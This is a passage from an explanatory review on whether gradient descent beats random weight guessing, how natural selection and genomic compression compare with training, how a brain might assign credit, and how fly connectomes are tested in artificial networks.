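They got this result by sorting the networks into groups with similar training loss and comparing the two methods within each group. They acknowledge in their slides that without this sorting gradient descent "would perform much much better", because guess and check mostly finds solutions with a higher loss. (A network that labels every example correctly can still have a high loss if it is barely confident.) The sorted comparison shows whether the method matters once the loss is fixed, but it leaves out a practical benefit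 of gradient descent for developers, which is that it reaches a lower loss.

### Separating the training method from the architecture

Peleg and Hein found that the original experiment's starting weights were a further problem. They made 2,000 networks with each method, using 16 examples of the digits 0 and 7. When gradient descent started from weights between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, its networks averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy on new images, compared with 82.8 per cent for guess and check. When it started from the smaller weights that developers normally use, its average rose to 96.3 per cent, while guess and check did no better than before.

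The scale of the weights makes no difference to guess and check, because multiplying all the weights in one layer by ten multiplies the final scores by ten, and the same class still has the highest score. It does affect gradient descent, which changes the weights less when the slope is closer to zero. If the right class leads by 1 point, the network gives it a probability of 0.73, and the slope for its score is −0.27. If it leads by 20 points, the slope is about −0.000000002. Weights between −1 and 1 produce large scores, so training almost stopped as soon as the network classified the examples correctly, even though the boundary between the two classes could still be very close to some of them. With smaller weights, training continued and moved the boundary away from the examples.

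Peleg and Hein also used gradient descent to further train networks found by guess-and-check. Nearly all of these networks became more accurate on new images, even though they already fitted all the training examples. So in this setting, the typical network that fits the training examples is clearly worse than the ones gradient descent reaches, and the best solutions take up little of the volume of all solutions.

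Peleg and Hein varied the network's width and depth to find out what the architecture contributes. If a change affects both methods in the same way, the cause must be the architecture, and if it affects only gradient descent, the cause must be the training. Wider layers made gradient descent more accurate but left guess and check about the same. Extra layers made guess and check worse, and made gradient descent worse or no better. They don't conclude that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do very well with plenty of data. They could only test two classes and at most 32 examples.

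### Why random weights favour simple functions

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) uses a proof to get past this limit on the number of examples. It assumes that some small network, the teacher, would label all data correctly, and examines how well a larger network with random weights, the student, generalises if it fits the training examples. Every weight takes one of Q possible values, including zero.

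Suppose the student has 10 inputs, 100 middle neurons and one output, which makes 1,100 weights, and the teacher has only two middle neurons. The student computes the same function as the teacher if two of its middle neurons copy the teacher's and the other 98 have an outgoing weight of zero. The 980 weights leading into those 98 neurons can then have any value, so only 120 weights have to be right (the 20 leading into the two copies and the 100 outgoing weights). With four possible values per weight, the chance of randomly drawing the teacher's function is at least 1/4¹²⁰. A function that needs all 100 neurons leaves far fewer weights free, so it is astronomically rarer. If every setting of the weights is equally likely, simple functions therefore come up far more often than complex ones.

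This makes it possible to calculate how many training examples are enough. A network that is wrong on a share ε of all data fits N random examples with a probability of at most e^(−εN). If the program makes K guesses, the expected number of such networks that fit by luck is at most K·e^(−εN), which is tiny once N is well above (ln K)/ε. If p is the chance of guessing a copy of the teacher, the program needs about 1/p guesses at most, since a copy of the teacher always fits. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that the error stays below ε, except with probability δ, if

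N > (ln(1/p) + 3·ln(2/δ))/ε

In the example, about 1,800 training examples are enough for an error below 10 per cent with 95 per cent certainty. The standard guarantee, which is based on all 1,100 weights, would require more than 15,000. The proof also shows that, among solutions that fit the training set, the share of bad ones shrinks exponentially as the set grows.

The coin-flip estimate is too pessimistic for large datasets, because a guess that copies the teacher fits any number of examples. But the limit on the number of guesses is still 4¹²⁰, or about 10⁷², for a network with 1,100 weights. The guarantee is also weaker for wider networks, because each extra middle neuron adds another weight that has to be zero. With 1,000 middle neurons instead of 100, the formula gives about 14,000 examples.

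The argument depends on a small teacher existing, which is hard to check because training small networks directly often fails to find good solutions even where they exist. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small the teacher would have to be to account for the accuracy of real networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For ResNet18, a standard image network with an error of about 30 per cent, the teacher could have about 241,000 weights, with each layer an eighth as wide. A network of that size can compute very complicated functions, so the assumption is not absurd. The proof doesn't show whether gradient descent does better than random guessing.

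### The chance of drawing a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated how rare one real language model is. Pythia 31M has about 31 million weights. They started from its trained weights and moved in many random directions, measuring how far they could go before the model's predictions changed by more than a small amount. From these distances they estimated the size of the region where the model behaves almost the same, and hence the chance that random starting weights would land there. It was about 1 in 10^360,000,000. (The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms.)

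The true chance could be far higher, because the method tends to underestimate the region's size and Scherlis and Belrose don't know by how much. The figure also covers only networks that behave like this particular model, and many others would predict text just as well. Still, the estimate would have to be wrong by hundreds of millions of orders of magnitude for guessing to be practical.

They also tested a prediction of the volume hypothesis on an image network with 3.4 million weights. They trained one version normally and "poisoned" another by also training it to fail on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training images well, but by the end of training the poisoned version generalised worse and occupied a smaller region, as the hypothesis predicts. This is limited evidence because it compares the regions around one good solution and one bad one, while the hypothesis concerns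 the total volume of all good solutions and of all bad ones.

Scherlis and Belrose doubt the strongest version of the hypothesis, that training picks among equally good fits purely according to their volume. They find it more plausible that volume determines which broad region training ends up in, while gradient descent's own biases affect which fit it reaches within that region.

### A case simple enough for proofs

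*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent is sometimes necessary. The task it studies is to recover a table of numbers from fewer measurements than the table has entries. Suppose the top row of a table is 2 and 4, and the bottom row starts with 3. The last number could be anything, but if the rows are multiples of each other, a pattern mathematicians call rank one, it must be 6.

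The network in this task multiplies several grids of weights, and the product is its version of the table. The depth is the number of grids, and the width is the size of the grids in between. The proof for width shows that guess and check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it is no better on the unmeasured part of the table than a random draw that ignores the data. Each entry in the product of wide grids is a sum of many random terms, so the entries behave almost like independent random numbers. A guess that has 2, 4 and 3 in the right places is then no more likely than any other guess to have 6 in the last place. Earlier work proved that gradient descent, starting from small weights, solves a version of this problem at any width, so the volume hypothesis fails here.

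Increasing depth has the opposite effect. The product of many random grids is nearly always close to rank one, so a deep network that gets 2, 4 and 3 right will probably also produce something close to 6. The proof shows that the chance of a poor result falls at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the depth. In experiments with five-by-five tables and 15 measurements, guess and check came close to gradient descent as the depth increased.

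Random weights generalise well when the functions they favour suit the data. The proof that depth helps assumes that the true table has rank one, the pattern that deep random products favour. Depth would presumably hurt if the table had a more complicated pattern. This may be why experiments on depth have given conflicting results. Extra layers hurt guess and check in Peleg and Hein's image tasks, but Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, found that extra layers helped the typical fitting network on a toy task with points arranged in spirals.

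### What changes with more training data

The strongest experimental support for the hypothesis comes from larger training sets. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treated each weight as a particle moving along a line and measured volume with a simulation method from physics. The method doesn't rely on random guesses happening to fit the data, so it works for networks with up to a million weights. Among networks with a low training loss, the typical ones were generally at least as accurate as those trained by well-tuned gradient descent. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one example it disappeared in wide ones.

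Gradient descent can also find a network that generalises worse than a typical network that fits the training data. In grokking, a network fits its training data long before it generalises. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* finds that gradient-based methods can get trapped in solutions that don't generalise, even though solutions that do generalise take up more volume in parameter space.

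Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the unfavourable experiments had used at most 32 examples and the favourable ones many more. They tested the range in between, with 30, 300 and 600 examples from all ten classes of MNIST and of Fashion-MNIST, a similar set with pictures of clothing. Their networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, and every weight was either +1 or −1. That leaves a finite number of possible networks, but at least 2^76,000, so nobody can count them one by one. Pakman and colleagues estimated the numbers with the Wang–Landau algorithm, which works like this:

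1. Give every combination of training accuracy and test accuracy the same estimate, g, of how many networks have it.
2. Flip a few weights at random and measure the two accuracies again.
3. Accept the change with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if this is more than 1. The program thus moves readily towards combinations that seem rare.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current combination by a factor f, which makes the program less likely to return there.
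5. Once the program has visited all the combinations about equally often, replace f with its square root and continue, until f is almost 1.

The visits can even out only if the estimates are proportional to the true numbers. Pakman and colleagues then found the most common test accuracy among networks that get every training example right. Guess and check would almost certainly produce a network with that accuracy. The longest run took 645 hours.

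The table gives the results for their basic design as percentages. Gradient descent, adapted to weights of +1 and −1, used all the examples at every step.

| Dataset and number of examples | Typical fitting network | Gradient descent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 30.2 |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 16.6 |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 27.1 |
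| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 9.1 |

When there are few examples, the networks that fit them vary greatly in how well they generalise, and gradient descent finds unusually good ones. More examples rule out more of the bad networks, so the remaining ones differ less and it matters less which one is chosen. Pakman and colleagues argue that this resolves the contradiction, because the training method matters most for small datasets and the architecture matters more as the data grow.

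This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't settle it. It covered three designs on two datasets, with and without random batches. In all twelve cases the gap shrank between 30 and 300 examples, but in four it grew again between 300 and 600. With 600 examples it was still 5 to 14 percentage points. The gap in percentage points shrinks partly because both methods get closer to 100 per cent accuracy. With the basic design on MNIST, the typical fitting network made 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent after 30 examples and 2.2 times as many after 600. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The favourable experiments also used a different kind of weight and a different way of measuring volume, so dataset size may not be the only reason for their results.

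In the same experiment, training on all the examples at every step gave a higher average accuracy than training on random batches in 16 of 18 comparisons. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs, and Pakman and colleagues used the same learning rate throughout. But gradient descent's advantage over guessing evidently doesn't depend on the randomness of the batches.

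### How far the results apply to large models

None of these studies compared guessing with training in networks close to the size of a modern language model. Pakman and colleagues stress that networks with only two possible values per weight differ from ordinary ones, and that their study wasn't meant to model large-scale training. The trend in their results suggests that volume could matter more for models with huge training sets. But large models are also very wide, and the results of Peleg and Hein and of Alexander and colleagues suggest that the training method matters more in wide networks. Nobody knows which of these effects is larger at that scale.

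It's unclear what guess and check would mean for a language model. A small image network can get all its training examples right, but no model can predict every token of ordinary text, which is partly unpredictable. The program would have to stop guessing once a network reached some chosen loss. Buzaglo and colleagues extend their proof to cases like this, but the number of examples it requires then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

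Pakman and colleagues also question whether volume is the right explanation. How well a network generalises depends on the new data it is given, so no set of weights is good in itself. They think a more basic explanation is that common architectures favour simple functions, which do well when the data follow simple patterns. On this view, much of a network's ability to generalise comes from its architecture and the data rather than from gradient descent.

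Even if that is right, training is not random guessing. The hypothesis is about how well networks that fit the training data generalise, and a program still has to find such a network. The chance estimate implies that fitting 600 examples from ten classes would take 10⁶⁰⁰ guesses. Random networks may do far better than chance, but a computer making a trillion guesses every second since the Big Bang would have made fewer than 10³⁰. Gradient descent routinely fits datasets of this size because it calculates which way to change the weights.

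## How genes, development and learning wire a brain

Gradient descent works because a computer can calculate which way to change every weight, but no computer does this for a brain. Natural selection changes the genes over many generations, the genes guide the growth of each new brain, and experience then alters its synapses. Here, selection and learning are efficient if they need few trials and little computation for a given improvement, and the genome is efficient if it specifies a working network with little stored information.

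### Natural selection as an optimiser

Natural selection happens when individuals vary, the variation affects how many offspring they leave, and the offspring resemble their parents. Suppose a quarter of a mouse population runs at 9 km/h, half at 10 and a quarter at 11. For every 100 offspring that the 10 km/h mice leave, the same number of slower mice leave 90 and the same number of faster mice leave 110. If the young run exactly as fast as their parents, the next generation averages 10.05 km/h.

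One can also get this gain of 0.05 by multiplying two numbers. The variance of the speeds is 0.5, and each extra km/h raises the relative number of offspring by 0.1. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives the rule from the Price equation, an identity for the change in any average:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w·Δz)

Here z is the trait, z̄ is its average, w is an individual's number of offspring relative to the average, and Δz is the difference between a parent and its offspring. The first term is the effect of selection. The second is zero if offspring copy their parents exactly.

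Real offspring don't, because some of the variation in speed comes from food, injury and luck. If only half of it is heritable, the gain is 0.025 instead of 0.05. Russell Lande put this into a general form in the 1970s:

Δz̄ = G · ∂(ln W̄)/∂z̄

G is the part of the trait's variance that offspring reliably inherit, and W̄ is the population's average fitness. *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) calls this equation "literally gradient ascent". It has the same form as the update rule for a network's weights, with G in place of the learning rate and a plus sign because fitness goes up.

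With several traits, G becomes a table that also records how the traits vary together. If the genes for speed also make fur thinner, selection for speed will thin the fur. A trait with no heritable variation won't respond to selection, however much the animals would benefit. Gradient descent can change any weight with a nonzero slope and doesn't need a suitable variant to appear first.

Lande's equation depends on strong assumptions. According to *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, many genes must affect each trait, and the trait must follow a bell curve. *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* adds that the population must be infinitely large and reproduce sexually. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*, objects that the related breeder's equation requires a bell curve in the parents' genotypes, which nobody can observe. Traits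 studied in natural populations often fail to change as predicted, or change in the opposite direction, because they are correlated with unmeasured traits.

Real populations are also finite, so luck in who breeds randomly changes how common each gene variant is, a process called genetic drift. Ronald Fisher thought that large populations climb steadily towards higher fitness. Sewall Wright thought that drift matters in small groups because it can carry a group through a dip in fitness to a higher peak. Grimmer proves that the two pictures are formally equivalent for asexual organisms, if one accounts for drift correctly.

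Frank goes further and writes natural selection, stochastic gradient descent and Adam as special cases of one formula. He describes the formula as a way of dividing up change, not an empirical hypothesis. It therefore can't show that the processes are equally efficient, since they get their slopes in very different ways.

### Why selection is slower than calculating the slope

Backpropagation computes all the slopes from one forward pass and one backward pass. In the mouse population, the slope exists only as the difference between 90 and 110 offspring, which takes whole lives to produce. Buckman notes that under some assumptions the expected change in a trait follows the gradient of fitness, but that backpropagation computes such an update vastly more efficiently.

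*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) describes evolution as optimisation that does not exploit a gradient. This differs from Grimmer's account mostly in wording, because evolution follows the gradient on average even though nothing calculates it. The paper attributes evolution's success to the massive numbers of individuals tested in parallel over hundreds of millions of years.

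Each animal's life provides very little information about individual genes. If a mouse has sharp eyes and weak legs, we can't tell from its number of offspring how much the eyes helped or the legs hurt. Separating the two effects requires comparing many mice with different combinations of genes. Evolution strategies have the same problem when they give a single score to a network with millions of altered weights. Selection is also slow. At 0.025 km/h per generation, the mice would need 40 generations to become 1 km/h faster, even if the slope and the heritable variance stayed the same.

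Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove an upper limit on the information that selection can add in one generation:

ΔD ≤ k·N·C

D measures, in bits, how far selection has moved the population away from what mutation and luck alone would produce. N is the size of the population, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. C is the average cost of selection, which depends on how unequal the animals' chances of reproducing are. If all have the same chance, C is zero and selection adds nothing. C also has an upper limit, because an animal can have only so many offspring.

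Mutations are undirected, but selection can still accumulate them into results that chance would almost never reach. Suppose ten positions in the DNA each work best with one of the four possible letters. A random sequence would have all ten right about once in a million times, since 4¹⁰ is 1,048,576. Under strong selection, population after population would end up with the same ten letters. By Hledík and colleagues' measure, those positions then hold 20 bits of information. At positions that selection doesn't affect, the letters would differ from one population to the next.

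Even a single random mutation doesn't necessarily have a random effect on the body. In *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022) give the example of blood vessels, which grow in response to signals from cells that need oxygen. A mutation that enlarges a muscle therefore doesn't need a second mutation to supply the muscle with blood. This flexible development itself evolved, and it makes later mutations more likely to be useful.

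### What fits in a genome

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of all possible connections has 302 × 302, or about 91,000, entries. The worm's genome has about 100 million base pairs, each of which can hold two bits, so in principle it could list every connection.

The human genome could not store a list of all the brain's connections. It has about 3 billion base pairs, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, and Hledík and colleagues think the real content is probably far smaller because much of the sequence is partly random. Shuvaev and colleagues round the capacity to 10⁹ bits and estimate that a list of the connections in the cortex would need at least 10¹⁵ bits. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Identifying one neuron among 10 billion takes about 33 bits, so listing 100 trillion connections takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits, not counting their strengths. Neuroscientists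 call this mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

Genes must therefore encode rules for growing connections. A short rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. Other rules depend on surface molecules that label cells and can guide growing axons. The genome can also reuse a rule many times, as in parts of the cortex where similar groups of cells repeat.

In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) reject the popular comparison of the genome to a blueprint. No stretch of DNA corresponds to a particular synapse in the way that each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the building. Genetically identical animals also develop differently, even in almost identical surroundings. Mitchell and Cheney instead compare the genome to the compressed layer in the middle of an image-generating network. Such a network can turn a short list of numbers into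 a new picture of a horse that has the typical features of horses but copies no earlier picture. In their comparison, the embryo's cells decompress the genome, and the physics and chemistry of those cells supply much of the detail.

Chance and experience can determine many connections without harm, and a network may work equally well with many different wirings, so the bottleneck doesn't show that all of those 10¹⁵ bits matter.

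### Innate structure or better learning

Anthony Zador, a co-author of the genomic bottleneck experiments, thinks animals owe most of their abilities to this inherited structure. His paper *A critique of pure learning* (2019) starts with how much experience networks need. One system that answers questions about pictures was trained on more than 10 million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every second for months to get that many. Many researchers concluded that the brain must have a much better learning method, perhaps one that needs no labels.

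Zador replies that most animals don't have time to learn much by any method. Squirrels jump between trees within months of birth, colts walk within hours, and spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch. The clearest evidence that such behaviour is inherited comes from deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by another species still dig like their biological parents.

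He also explains why selection would favour inborn skill. In his example, two species are equally capable as adults, but one is born with 98 per cent of its adult ability, while the other is born with 50 per cent and needs a month to learn the rest. More of the first species survive that month, and they can breed sooner. Learning is worth the delay if it eventually leads to better performance, for instance because the surroundings change within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit trees are.

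Inherited structure can also make learning faster. When young rats first leave the nest, some cells in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, already begin to respond to particular places. An innate tendency to represent places this way helps the rat learn a map of its surroundings.

The evidence for inborn behaviour is strong, but it supports Zador's view much better for spiders than for people. He acknowledges that humans are an outlier, with perhaps the longest learning period of any animal. Genes don't encode the words of a language, so a child has to learn them, and inherited structure would have to make that learning quicker. The foster-mother experiments don't test whether it does. Zador's remark that networks come nowhere near a four-year-old's language is out of date, though his argument about animals doesn't depend on it.

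### Growing a large network from a small one

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a short set of rules can specify a network that works before it learns. They used a smaller network, called the genomic network because it represents the genome, to generate the weights of a larger network that represents the brain and does the task.

For the handwritten digits of MNIST, every neuron in the larger network has a ten-bit label. The genomic network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces the whole network. A label can be short even when the network is huge (34 bits can distinguish 10 billion neurons), so the genomic network can grow much more slowly than the network it generates.

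Training alternated between the two:

1. Train the larger network on part of the data, starting from random weights in the first round.
2. Train the genomic network to reproduce the resulting weights from the neurons' labels.
3. Use its output as the larger network's starting weights for the next round.

After 500 rounds, Shuvaev and colleagues tested the larger network with the weights it had received from the genomic network, without further training. They also used CIFAR-10, the set of small colour photographs. Random weights score about 10 per cent on either task. The digit network had 636,010 weights and the photograph network had about 1.4 million.

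| Task | Compression | Right before training (%) | Right after ordinary training, uncompressed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 322-fold | 94 | 98 |
| MNIST | 470-fold | 91 | 98 |
| MNIST | 1,038-fold | 79 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92-fold | 76 | 89 |
| CIFAR-10 | 146-fold | 72 | 89 |
| CIFAR-10 | 361-fold | 56 | 89 |

Shuvaev and colleagues generated a network from fewer than 2,000 numbers, a 322-fold compression, and it classified 94 per cent of new digits correctly. When they shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance, so the result depended on where each weight went. The shuffled network still learned faster than one with ordinary random weights, which suggests that the overall mix of weight sizes helps later learning even when the weights are in the wrong places.

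The photograph network started with more skill but did not learn faster. Its learning curve matched that of an ordinary network, minus the early part. The genomic network for digits learned Fashion-MNIST, a similar set with pictures of clothing, slightly more slowly than a network starting from random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits.

Transfer worked better on harder tasks. Shuvaev and colleagues used genomic networks trained on photographs as the starting point for training on images of house numbers. Training then took about one pass through the data instead of about 20. Copying all the original weights helped just as much, but the compressed version passed on 92 times fewer numbers. When they transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50 per cent accuracy after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for direct copying. Transferring only the last two layers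 slowed learning. The early layers seem to respond to features that many kinds of picture share, and compression may keep those features while removing detail that suits only one dataset.

In the video game BeamRider, the generated network played almost as well before training as a trained one, even at about 3,500-fold compression. In another task, a simulated cheetah had to run, but with ordinary training it often learned to tumble or slide on its back, which earned high rewards. After 4.9-fold compression of the network, the cheetah ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half.

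These results show that compact wiring rules can specify useful networks, but not that blind evolution would find those rules. Shuvaev and colleagues trained both networks by gradient descent. In their procedure, each round's learned weights also shape the next round's "genome", as if parents could pass on what they had learned, which they acknowledge is biologically unrealistic. The innate skill also required a lot of training. The MNIST experiment used 500 rounds of 10,000 images, or 5 million presentations. The compression also falls far short of the human ratio of roughly a million to one.

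A few other studies use selection to shape part of the network. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass, who used evolution strategies to set the connection probabilities between cell types. The resulting networks could control movement and do simple computations without learning first. In *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026), networks grown from a compact genome were competent 8.4 times as often as randomly wired ones, and the wiring mattered more than learning during their lifetime. However, the random networks also had a different mix of weight sizes, which could explain part of the gap.

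### What the modular-reservoir study adds

Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on memory tasks in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*. In one task, the network reads a string of zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones in the last n digits is odd or even, for every n up to a limit N. When the network masters one limit, the program adds a copy of its basic module, a group of 20 to 80 neurons, for the next. The connections inside the copy stay fixed, as is usual in a "reservoir", but the program still has to find good connections between modules.

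Backpropagation can train these connections directly, but with 80 neurons per module, every new link between modules adds 80 × 80 = 6,400 weights to train. In a second version, Hamidi and colleagues had a small network generate the connections, so the number of trained weights hardly grew as they added modules. Both versions learned tasks of the same difficulty.

The generated connections were much more regular from one module to the next, with average correlations between 0.67 and 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 for directly trained connections. They also tolerated random disturbance better in small modules. But the small network was sensitive to its random starting weights, and some runs took a long time to start improving. Its advantage in small modules was also limited if one counts only trained weights.

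Backpropagation again trained both versions, so the study is evidence that gradient descent can find compact wiring rules when it trains a generator. Ordinary training puts no pressure on the wiring to be compressible.

### How a brain might assign credit

Genes leave a great deal for a brain to learn, so it also needs some form of credit assignment, a way to determine which synapses to change. When you reach for a cup and miss, millions of synapses have taken part in the movement, but only some of them should change. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* treats it as an open question how a brain could use backpropagation to solve this problem. Networks trained by backpropagation to recognise images or navigate develop some responses like those of neurons in the corresponding brain areas. This makes it plausible that the brain uses a related method, but different learning methods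 could lead to similar responses.

There are three standard objections to backpropagation in the brain:

- Spikes. Neurons send pulses that either happen or don't, so a tiny change in a synapse often has no effect on the output, and the slope is zero. Models can avoid this by using the rate of pulses, which varies more smoothly.
- Two-way signals. An axon normally carries pulses in one direction. The backward pass needs a route for errors to travel the other way, without mixing them up with the signals from the forward pass. The cortex has many connections that run backwards, but it is unclear whether they carry errors of the right kind.
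- Symmetric weights. In the two-weight network, the slope for h is the output error times w2. A synapse earlier in the chain has no obvious access to the strength of a later one, and a separate backward connection would need to have the same strength.

Feedback alignment removes the need for symmetry by sending the error back through fixed random weights. In the two-weight network, with w1 = 1, w2 = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, if the backward connection has a strength of −0.3 instead of 0.5, its sign is wrong and w1 moves the wrong way. The output rises from 1 to almost 2, drops to about −2.5, and then reaches its target of 3 after 19 steps, with the weights near −1.54 and −0.97. By then, w2 has become negative like the backward connection, so the feedback moves w1 in the right direction. Exact backpropagation brought the output to about 2.98 in two steps. Feedback alignment works well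 in some small networks but has had trouble matching backpropagation in deep ones on hard image tasks.

Predictive coding lets the neurons' activity settle before any weights change. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the differences serve as error signals. In the same example, the input predicts that h will be 2, while the target of 3 pulls h upwards. The activity settles at h = 2.8, where the sum of the two squared errors is smallest, leaving errors of 0.8 at the middle neuron and 1.6 at the output. Each weight then changes by 0.1 times the signal entering its connection times the error at the other end, so w1 rises by 0.16 and w2 by 0.448. The output becomes 2.20, close to the 2.16 from one step of backpropagation. Each change uses only signals at the two ends of the connection, but the brain would need a way to represent the errors and would have to let the activity settle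 first.

Prospective configuration is the broader idea that activity first moves towards the pattern that learning should produce, and synapses then change to preserve it. In backpropagation, the weights change first and the activity changes as a result. Supporters argue that letting activity settle first can reduce interference, because other connections can compensate for a change before it damages something the network already does well.

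Reward-modulated perturbation is closer to trial and error. A neuron's activity varies at random, and a signal broadcast through the brain indicates whether things went better than expected. If h happens to rise from 2 to 2.1, the loss falls from 2 to 1.90, so the synapses that made the neuron more active get stronger. No error has to travel backwards, but many other neurons vary at the same time, which makes the method much slower than backpropagation in large networks.

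The brain has some of the parts needed for trial-and-error learning. Many neurons that release dopamine become more active when a reward is better than expected and less active when it is worse. Their activity could serve as a broadcast signal. In songbirds, one region of the forebrain adds variation to the song, and silencing it makes the song more uniform and disrupts learning in young birds.

Backpropagation gives each neuron its own signal instead of broadcasting the same one to all of them. Francioni, Harnett and colleagues looked for signals specific to each neuron in mice. They connected two small groups of neurons in the cortex to a display, and the mouse earned a reward by making one group more active and the other less active. Signals in the neurons' distant dendrites, the branches that receive input, carried information about reward and error. The sign of this information depended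 on which group the neuron belonged to, and disrupting the signals impaired learning.

This is some of the most direct evidence that the cortex can tailor teaching signals to individual neurons, but it doesn't show that the brain uses backpropagation. The chosen neurons controlled the display directly, so the experiment didn't test whether the brain can accurately assign credit back through several stages of neurons. Nobody knows how the brain computes these signals, how common they are, or whether different regions use different methods, so it is too early to say whether the brain's learning rule is more or less efficient than backpropagation.

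### What training should be compared with

Training a network is usually compared to learning during an animal's lifetime, with weights corresponding to synapses and both changing with experience. The main objection is that training usually starts from random weights, while an animal starts with wiring that natural selection has shaped. Zador points out that engineers use "learning" for any process that extracts regularities from data and stores them in a network's parameters, a definition that would include much of what evolution did for animals.

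Buckman instead compares training to evolution and in-context learning to a person's learning, which fits better in some ways. Evolution and pretraining are both slow, and both happen before an individual brain or a running model learns from a few examples. He also suggests that a species can lose old abilities as it evolves new ones, much as a network can forget one skill when it trains on another.

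He raises two objections himself. The first is that large language models have more parameters than human DNA has letters. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up 1.6 trillion bits, more than 250 times the most the genome can hold, so pretraining doesn't have to compress its results nearly as much as the genomic bottleneck requires. The second is that a model at the start of a conversation can do far more than a newborn baby. A further difficulty is that in-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, whereas a person's learning alters synapses and can last for decades.

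Evolution and pretraining also make improvements differently. Selection acts on genes that influence how a brain grows, and each life gives only a rough measure of how well those genes work. Pretraining changes the connections directly, using an error computed for every token. In this way it resembles learning in the brain more than evolution does, even if the brain doesn't use backpropagation.

Kaznatcheev and Kording propose a third analogy, in which training corresponds to an organism's development and evolution corresponds to the history of research. New network designs inherit features from earlier papers, with variations, and designs that perform badly tend to disappear. On this view, even a network with random starting weights benefits from the decades of trial and error that produced its architecture and training method. Convolutional networks, for example, have built-in assumptions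 that suit images, and their designers drew partly on the visual cortex.

Lifetime learning is the closest match for how training changes connections. Kaznatcheev and Kording's analogy accounts for where the designs came from. Buckman's is most useful for comparing starting points, because pretraining has to supply both what an animal inherits and much of what it learns while growing up.

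## What happens when measured brain wiring is used in an artificial network

The most direct way to test whether evolved structure is better is to build a brain's measured wiring into an artificial network and compare it with a network that uses a scrambled version of that wiring. "Efficient" here mainly means performance for a given amount of wiring, which researchers measure as either the number of connections or their total length. Some of the results also concern how quickly a network learns.

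### How the test works

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Most of these experiments use the fruit fly, because researchers have mapped its whole brain synapse by synapse with electron microscopes. The FlyWire map of a female's brain has 139,255 neurons. Newer maps also include the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord.

A connectome shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses. It doesn't show how easily each neuron fires, how strong a single synapse is, or how fast a synapse changes during learning, so the modeller has to supply these. A typical experiment goes like this:

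1. Turn every neuron into a unit and every connection into a weight. Where the fly has no connection, the network has none either.
2. Choose the missing numbers, or train them by gradient descent.
3. Make rewired controls, which are scrambled copies of the connectome that keep chosen properties of the original.
4. Give the real and the rewired networks the same tasks and compare their scores.

### Why the choice of control decides the answer

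The crudest control is a fully random graph with the same number of neurons and connections. It loses almost all other structure, including the variation in how many connections each neuron receives. For example, a map of a male fly's nervous system has 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections, or about 153 per neuron. If those connections were placed at random, nearly every neuron would receive between 115 and 190 of them, whereas real neurons vary far more and some act as hubs. The connectome may therefore outperform a random graph simply because it has hubs.

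Degree-preserving rewiring rules out that explanation. The program picks two connections, say from A to B and from C to D, and swaps their targets, so that A connects to D and C to B. After millions of swaps, every neuron has different partners but the same number of incoming and outgoing connections. A connectome that outperforms this control must benefit from something more specific than these counts, such as pairs of neurons that connect in both directions.

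Even this control does not account for distance, so it can join neurons at opposite ends of the brain. In an animal, that would take a long fibre, which needs a lot of material and energy. Spatially constrained rewiring therefore allows swaps only between nearby neurons, or only between connections of similar length. It tests whether the exact wiring is better than other wirings that a fly would have the resources to build and maintain.

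### Walking, adding and describing with a fly's wiring

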